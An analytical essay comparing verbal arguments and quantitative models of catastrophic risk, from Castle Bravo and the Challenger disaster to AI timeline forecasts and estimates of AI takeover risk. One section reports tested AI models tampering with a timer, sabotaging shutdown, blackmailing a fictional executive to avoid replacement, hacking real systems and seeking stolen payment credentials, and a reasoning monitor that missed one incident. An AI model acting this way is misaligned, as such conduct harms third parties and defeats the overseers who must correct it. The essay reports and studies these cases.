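The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, had a harder task because they needed an accurate estimate of the yield, not just a safe limit. They expected about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb produced 15. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

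*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) rejects the usual explanation, that the designers overlooked reactions in lithium-7, the more common form of lithium. Ord and colleagues use that explanation as a dramatic example of a model that was too narrow. The designers did treat lithium-7 very crudely, and within months of the test Los Alamos had raised its estimate of a key reaction more than sixfold. In modern calculations, however, lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion. Scientists at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, checked this with their own software and got similar results.

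Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers made some other mistake, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood. Finding an omission in a failed model therefore does not prove that the omission caused the failure.

The designers had also done better than the story suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) write in *Castle Bravo* that the yield was "not a total surprise". Eleven days before the test, the scientists in charge received the designers' upper limit for safety planning, which was about 15 megatons. The best estimate was too low by a factor of 2.5, but the limit was about right. A limit is easier to get right than a best estimate because a modeller who is unsure of an input can choose the more dangerous value, although this does not help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

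### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

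NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one per 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimated rate and 39% at the engineers' estimated rate.

The best evidence available in 1986 was a safety officer's finding that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, a base rate of one in 24. Feynman thought that a failure rate of one in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it slightly below one in 100. NASA objected that the rockets in the officer's count had carried no people. It had also lost faith in calculations of risk during the Apollo programme, when an analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The administrator stopped such work, and his decision seemed right after the Moon landings succeeded.

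NASA had a model of the rubber O-rings that failed on *Challenger*. The rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. Analysts fitted a curve to data on a similar material, but some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. Officials also noted that the worst erosion was only a third as deep as a cut that made a ring fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so the curve could not predict the damage on an unusually cold morning.

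Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to calculate the Shuttle's risk at earlier stages. Benjamin and colleagues report that the result for the first flight was one in 12. One earlier analysis had put the risk at one in 35, and another had put it between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If the risk had stayed at one in 12, the chance of the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* would have been about one in eight, so NASA was lucky, but not extraordinarily so. It treated the safe flights as evidence that the damaged seals were acceptable.

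The risk of losing a shuttle hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. It fell significantly only after accidents had exposed those causes. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, reports that by 2009 NASA's model put the risk at one in 85 per flight. This was close to the record at the time, which was two losses in 129 flights, or about one in 65. But the modellers already knew about both accidents, so this was not a successful forecast.

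### How verbal arguments go wrong

A warning with no rate or date, such as Perrow's "at some time", gives people no way to decide how much precaution is enough. The warnings before the *Challenger* launch were more useful. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a possible catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Price recounts that a NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The engineers had tied the danger to the temperature, which anyone could check, so NASA could have waited for a warmer day. The manager's question would have been fair if they had warned only that rockets are dangerous.

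Verbal arguments also tend to follow one chain of causes and assume everything else stays the same. Ehrlich expected famine because he underestimated how much more food farmers would grow. Adaptation can make reassurances wrong too, as when weeds evolved resistance to glyphosate. Models can fail in the same way, as the forecasts of energy demand did. Forecasters can better judge how strong the response will be by asking who will notice the problem, whether they gain by solving it, and whether they have time. Farmers notice a poor harvest within months and earn more by growing a better one, whereas people who used spray cans could not see the ozone layer and gained nothing personally by protecting it.

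Vague terms can make a claim impossible to disprove. NASA wrote that for a vehicle carrying people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The claim was ambiguous even though it included a number. People can also change what a word means when the evidence contradicts their claim. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. NASA may have been right that cracks grew slowly enough to catch, but changing the definition was not evidence that they did.

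Long arguments can be persuasive because every step sounds likely. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. But the conclusion may still be true if there are other ways to reach it. If a disaster could happen in five independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 41%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one scenario has therefore not calculated the chance of the disaster.

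Arguments for safety have the same weakness. The Brookhaven estimate needed about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. For the later collider at CERN, physicists offered several arguments that did not all depend on each other. They argued that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate at once. If one did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the Earth to the same danger. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

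If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong only one time in 1,000. But arguments can fail together if they aren't independent, for example if they all rely on the same mistaken theory.

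## How have verbal arguments and models about AI done so far?

The best-known verbal arguments about AI risk described several kinds of bad behaviour that researchers have since observed, mostly in tests. But some of the people who made these arguments badly misjudged how AI would develop. Numerical forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too slow than too fast. Nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe.

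### Misstated goals, self-preservation and deception

In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for people to step in. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He illustrated the danger with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and get it as compensation for their son's death.

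Researchers now see mild versions of this fairly often. In June 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer instead. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes more serious cases. Anthropic's Claude models had to retrieve a secret text from a target machine. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. In four incidents, Claude broke into real systems. One model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic did not discover one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August.

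Wiener deserves credit for describing the mechanism, but his warning was too broad to be a hard test of verbal arguments. Programmers in 1960 already knew that computers follow their instructions even when the programmer meant something else.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and to gather resources, unless its designers prevent this. For example, a chess robot would resist being switched off because it cannot win games while it is off. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagreed, arguing that evolution gave animals a survival instinct but that a machine would have none unless somebody built it in.

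Palisade Research, another nonprofit, tested this in 2025 by giving models a series of maths problems and warning them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 runs with instructions to allow it. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not trained o3 to protect itself, so this result supports Omohundro's argument. But two researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, so conflicting instructions may explain much of it. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so the behaviour Omohundro predicted may be partly due to causes other than the one he gave.

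The Anthropic incidents include a clearer example of resource-seeking. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and needed an email address to register. Getting an address required a phone number, so it tried to buy a number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for it. When this failed, it found a free email service. It sought money as a means to an end, as Omohundro would have expected, but Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

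In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with goals its makers would reject might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being shut down or retrained, and turn on them once it was strong enough. Nobody can test this "treacherous turn" yet, but the argument also implies that a capable system may behave better when it thinks people are watching. Anthropic reported results consistent with this in June 2025, from a test where models could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

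The 2026 incidents fit Bostrom's account less well. Claude never tried to hide what it had done, and Anthropic attributed its behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept stating that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Wiener, Omohundro and Bostrom had not warned about this kind of rationalisation, but it can defeat oversight as deception can. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

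There are also reasons not to infer too much from the absence of concealment. In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers. The September assessment does not cover a separate incident, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But it was looking for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed a hidden goal that never involved the internet.

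Nobody has yet observed an AI hiding a goal for months while it waited for a chance to act, or taking control from the people who run it. Bostrom's argument makes this absence hard to interpret, because a patient system would look just like an honest one until it acted. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected a "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values reveals them before it is clever enough to deceive anyone. The clumsy misbehaviour of 2025 and 2026 looks more like what Goertzel expected, though more capable systems may be less clumsy.

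### Misunderstood wishes and sudden leaps

Many early warnings involved machines that took requests too literally, with disastrous results. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting device to get your mother out of a burning building. The device gets her out by blowing up the building. Today's chatbots would interpret the request to mean that you wanted her alive. They learned to do this without anyone spelling it out. Robert Wright notes in a book extract published in Fortune (2026) that nobody even gave them a dictionary. They learned what words mean by training to predict the next one.

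Yudkowsky has replied that he never doubted that a clever machine could understand people, but worried that it would not care. Bostrom likewise wrote that an AI might know what its programmers meant and still do something else. The timer case supports them, because when METR asked o3 afterwards whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. But the early warnings overstated how hard it would be to make a machine judge outcomes as a person would. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that the early writers had expected this to be very hard, and that GPT-4 could already do it quite well. AI companies now use this ability in training, by having models judge whether answers follow written rules.

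In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky also argued that one small team could build a system that improved itself so quickly, perhaps in weeks or even hours, that nobody else could catch up. Hanson expected gradual progress spread over many organisations, and so far he has been closer to right. Progress has depended on enormous data centres, and the leading American companies were zero to two months apart at the end of 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

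A leap could still happen if AI takes over AI research, and smooth progress so far is only weak evidence about what would happen then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

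### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published an influential quantitative model of when "transformative AI", with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's, would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, the "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one from all the animal brains in evolutionary history.
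2. Estimate how fast the available computation grows. This depends on how much companies spend, how cheap computing becomes and how much better algorithms get, since a better algorithm achieves more on the same hardware.
3. Find the year in which the available computation reaches the amount needed.

If growth is steady, the wait is:

years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

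The median date was about 2053. In 2022 Cotra moved her own forecast up to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and got 2043.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 check by John Crox, who found that effective computation had been growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. If the computation needed were a trillion times what is available, closing the gap would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, its forecast date moved to 2030.

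Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold because she thought progress on narrow tasks would overstate progress towards transformative AI, but the actual figure was about 3-fold. She had said that this was the input she had spent the least time on, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised her for it.

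Unlike the ozone models, Cotra's model failed mainly because of a wrong input. Its central assumption, that more computation would keep producing better AI, has held up well. Yudkowsky objected that some new kind of AI would make the calculation irrelevant. No such AI has appeared, although he was right that 2050 was probably too late.

The corrected date of 2030 can't yet be counted as a success, though, because transformative AI has not arrived. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, notes that the date matches current opinion, but current opinion can be wrong too. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the model as a way to set limits on the date. That defence looks weaker now, because the model put the chance of transformative AI arriving by today's median forecast date at less than 10%.

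### METR's trend and *AI 2027*

METR's 2025 model was much simpler. It gave AI models and skilled people the same software tasks, timed the people, and found the length of task at which each model succeeded half the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and roughly every three and a half months since 2024. METR extended the line into the future, much as forecasters of solar costs had done. Its formula is:

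time horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months passed ÷ doubling time)

In early 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, meaning it could finish tasks that take a person about that long. Over twenty months, that horizon would grow to about 7 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 32 hours if it doubled every four. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The four-month doubling time was therefore the more accurate forecast, although the two measurements are not strictly comparable because METR has changed its set of tasks since 2025.

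The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

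The trend also mostly covers work that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may go on to kill everyone. One of its two timelines models extended METR's trend until AI could do an AI researcher's coding job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes:

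4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The curve may still be useful as a short-term approximation, but the data could not justify choosing it. There were only 11 data points, and titotal found another curve that fitted them about equally well. The first curve predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second predicts a horizon of a few months.

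The team preferred its other model, which started from the date when AI would match the best human score on a set of research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the program used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the curve had informed those dates. The dates were still numerical judgements, but a reader could easily have mistaken them for results of the curve.

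The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. In early 2026, it estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Scores on one coding test had risen from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than expected. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90% of the prediction. The scenario had been right about the automation of coding in early 2026 but wrong that China would merge its AI projects. These grades depend on which measures the team chose to count, but a scenario this specific could have failed much more obviously.

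Lifland also reports that in 2025 the model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028. He set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and now thinks 2030 looks better. Neither date has arrived, but if he is right, his numerical judgement will have been more accurate than the model.

### What forecasters expected

Most other AI forecasts are numerical judgements. The largest scored set comes from the 2022 tournament in which AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The table shows the probabilities that experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasts) gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

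| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, these results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That overstates the difference, because fast progress in language models probably explains all four results. Over all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same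 with political experts.

Forecasters were still underestimating AI in 2026. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the institute asked respondents to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3 hours and 24 minutes. On 8 May, METR reported that a model could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with the same reliability.

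In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the experts' answers gives only about a 40% chance of such AI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

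Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result had been about 2054.

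Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had overestimated that year's benchmark results. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another person's estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems about nine months after the year ended. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on total employment or economic output by now, so the underestimates were mainly about what AI can do.

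### Does accuracy about capability carry over to catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on existential risk. The tournament therefore gives no evidence that people who forecast AI progress well are also better at forecasting disaster, which would be a reason to trust their risk estimates more. But the analysis used only 38 questions, and only some were about AI, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

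There is a good reason to expect little connection. If only a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe | very capable AI)

Benchmarks help us estimate whether AI will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but not whether it would then cause one. Suppose Ann and Ben both put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become capable enough and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Ben is certain that AI will become capable enough, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. If rapid progress convinces Ann that AI will become capable enough, her estimate should rise to 10%, while Ben's should stay at 1%. We need to know the reasons behind people's estimates to tell who should change their mind.

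In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an expert elicitation on biological risks from language models that separated the two factors. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this no earlier than 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025. They were badly wrong about capability, but this does not show whether 1.5% is too high or too low. At 1.5% a year, the chance of no such epidemic in the 20 months since April 2025 was about 97.5%, compared with 99.5% at 0.3% a year.

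## How much weight should an argument for AI risk without numbers carry?

An argument for AI risk without numbers can justify cheap precautions and further research, but it is a weak basis for very costly policies such as halting AI development. Adding a personal probability estimate makes the argument clearer but doesn't add evidence for it. Researchers have begun to build models of AI risk, but they can't yet check the models' results for the worst outcomes.

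### Should governments ignore the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, calculating from an accepted theory, or relying on personal judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether we could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts to the rate of large ones. Nobody knows of a similar theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022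 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk ran from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and "experts feel that the risk is 3%" is a poor one, especially when the restrictions mainly burden one group, such as companies that rely on freely available AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

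They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join the field. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high. But this score doesn't explain the tournament's extinction estimates, because the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

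Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. One reader replied that uncertainty about the risk means it could also be high, and asked why the policies shouldn't have to work in that case too. They answer that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but that is a forecast of the kind they distrust.

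Their more recent position puts less emphasis on probabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think slow human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They want a broad set of defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected.

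Resilience is attractive because it helps against many dangers, whatever their probabilities. It would help with a cyberattack or an epidemic, but hardly at all once an AI had taken control. The claim that organisations will slow AI down is also a verbal argument, with a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how long the delay would be.

### Are numbers better than vague words?

Scott Alexander defends stating probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). An expert might say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, but the same phrase also describes reaching Pluto by then, which is far less likely. A space agency might act differently if the chance of reaching Mars were 5% rather than 25%, so an expert who has an opinion should give the number.

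Alexander adds that someone can give a probability without knowing much. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin we know is biased if we don't know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind a probability can ask the person who gave it.

We might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin we know is fair and to one whose bias we don't know. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin's chance is still 50%, but the other's would be 92% if we had thought every degree of bias equally likely. A government deciding whether to act immediately or wait for more evidence needs to know how far new evidence could move its estimate, and the 50% alone doesn't show that.

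People also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

Alexander points out that good forecasters are well calibrated, and that even the last digit of a forecast like 23% is informative. That evidence comes from questions whose answers are now known, and people's accuracy on those questions has been almost unrelated to their views on AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one can give a probability to a unique event, but they disagree with him about whether anyone's probability of extinction is reliable enough for policy.

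### Does multiplying many steps make the risk look too small?

Instead of guessing the final probability, a forecaster can divide the argument into steps and judge each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, giving each step a probability that assumed the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, people can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level, at a reasonable cost (65%).
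2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making dangerous ones that still look useful (40%).
4. Some of the dangerous ones seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Humanity permanently loses control (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

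Eliezer Yudkowsky and others object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too low a result, partly because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each deserve 99% but get 90%, the result falls from 90% to 35%. People also judge the later steps by what they know today, although anyone who reached those steps would have learned a lot on the way. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave each a 50% chance, and got about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived four stages would have had a much better than 50% chance of surviving the fifth.

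Learning about earlier steps can also lower the later probabilities. By step 5 of Carlsmith's argument, AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. This suggests that our defences are poor, but it would also alarm governments into acting. The overall estimate could therefore be too high or too low. A forecaster can check by estimating the whole risk directly, or by using fewer steps, and looking for the reason if the answers disagree.

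The result is also very sensitive to the inputs, and few people can tell whether a step's probability is 40% or 50%. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the total would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 2%.

Bates instead concludes from such uncertainty that averages are misleading, and that it is more informative to say the risk is more likely than not below 3%. This describes the uncertainty well, but it can mislead someone making a decision. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1%, but the chance of disaster is the simple average, about 5%. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the 10% case.

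### Thought experiments as evidence

An argument can also count as evidence without a probability for each step. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt observes that AI systems often gain abilities nobody designed just by being made larger, so today's systems are an incomplete guide to future ones. Steinhardt uses human beings as a second guide and, as a third, thought experiments about what a very capable optimiser would do.

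It seems sensible to use arguments like Omohundro's to choose what to test, since thought experiments have been more useful for that than for predicting the results. In 2008 nobody could have learned from existing programs that a language model might sabotage its own shutdown, but his argument gave a reason to look for it. It is harder to decide how much weight a thought experiment should get when it conflicts with other guides to AI risk. Real systems have behaved only roughly as such arguments predicted, and the same tradition of reasoning overstated how hard it would be to make machines understand what people want.

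### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

Many warnings against developing a technology are based only on the claim that it *could* lead to a terrible outcome. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these "mere possibility arguments". Such an argument is sometimes enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol and points it at his own head for fun, "it may be loaded" is a sufficient reason to stop him, because he loses nothing by putting it down.

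But people can invent arguments without numbers against almost anything. Hansson recounts in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that in 1969 some people feared "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all ordinary water on Earth into polywater and end life. Chemists soon showed that it did not exist. Hansson also warns that if only one side of a dispute has passionate or well-funded supporters, the public may hear only the possibilities that favour that side.

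Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, later proposed a five-step procedure for sorting these arguments. We can apply it to the usual argument that AI might take over, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises as follows. People find it hard to specify what they want, and almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources. An AI that improves itself might become far more intelligent than we are, resist our attempts to correct it, and take over.

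1. **Look for possibilities that point the other way.** Advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, for example by stopping a deadly epidemic.
2. **Use science to refute or sharpen each possibility.** Nothing has refuted the takeover argument as chemistry refuted polywater. Tests have shown some of the predicted behaviour, though unclear instructions may explain part of it.
3. **Apply two symmetry tests.** One looks for an opposite effect of the technology, and the other asks whether the harm is just as plausible without it.
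4. **Judge how serious the possibility is.** It is more serious if it is new, has no limits in space or time, and disturbs a complex system. An AI takeover would meet all three criteria.
5. **Imagine looking back.** For each way things might turn out, ask whether today's decision would still seem defensible.

The test of opposite effects is the harder one for the takeover argument. If the claim is only that AI could kill everyone, the reply that AI could save everyone cancels it. Defenders of the argument must show that takeover is more plausible than rescue. Their best reason is that if most goals give an AI cause to seek power, a takeover could happen without anyone intending it. A rescue requires a threat that would otherwise kill everyone and that only AI could stop, and in many cases a safer AI built some years later could stop it too. This reason depends on the claim about goals, which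 researchers still dispute.

Hansson uses the test of other causes against the complaint that nanotechnology will widen inequality, since almost any useful technology might do that. The vague warning that AI may have some unknown disastrous effect fails the test for the same reason. The takeover argument passes when humanity as a whole is deciding whether to build the machines, because they cannot take over if nobody builds them. It may fail for a single company. If competitors would build the same system a few months later, stopping alone would barely reduce the risk, so the argument gives the company a better reason to seek an agreement than to stop.

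Hansson's procedure, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look from different futures, supports moderate precautions. If AI turns out to be harmless, people will probably forgive the money spent on testing and on reliable ways to shut systems down. They would find it harder to forgive a fifty-year ban that delayed cures for common diseases. If AI causes a disaster, it will seem inexcusable to have ignored models that resisted shutdown. But the procedure doesn't measure the size of the risk, so it cannot show whether a six-month pause is justified.

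### How far should a warning change our minds?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a warning can change the probability of harm. Suppose 2% of new technologies turn out to be catastrophically harmful, and warnings precede 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 20 are harmful, and 12 of those come with warnings. The other 980 are harmless, and 196 of those come with warnings. Of the 208 technologies with warnings, 12 are harmful, so a warning raises the probability of harm from 2% to about 5.8%.

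The table changes the inputs.

| Probability before the warning | Harmful technologies with warnings | Harmless technologies with warnings | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 60% | 50% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 20% | 0.3% |

If people warn about harmless technologies nearly as often as about harmful ones, a warning is almost no evidence that a technology is harmful. We cannot calculate these rates from historical counts of false alarms, because the counts include only technologies that people warned about, and nobody has listed all the harmless ones that caused no alarm.

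The starting probability matters just as much, and history alone cannot determine it. Alexander notes that technologies hardly ever destroy the world, which suggests a very low number, but that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Forecasters have to use their judgement to decide how much more likely.

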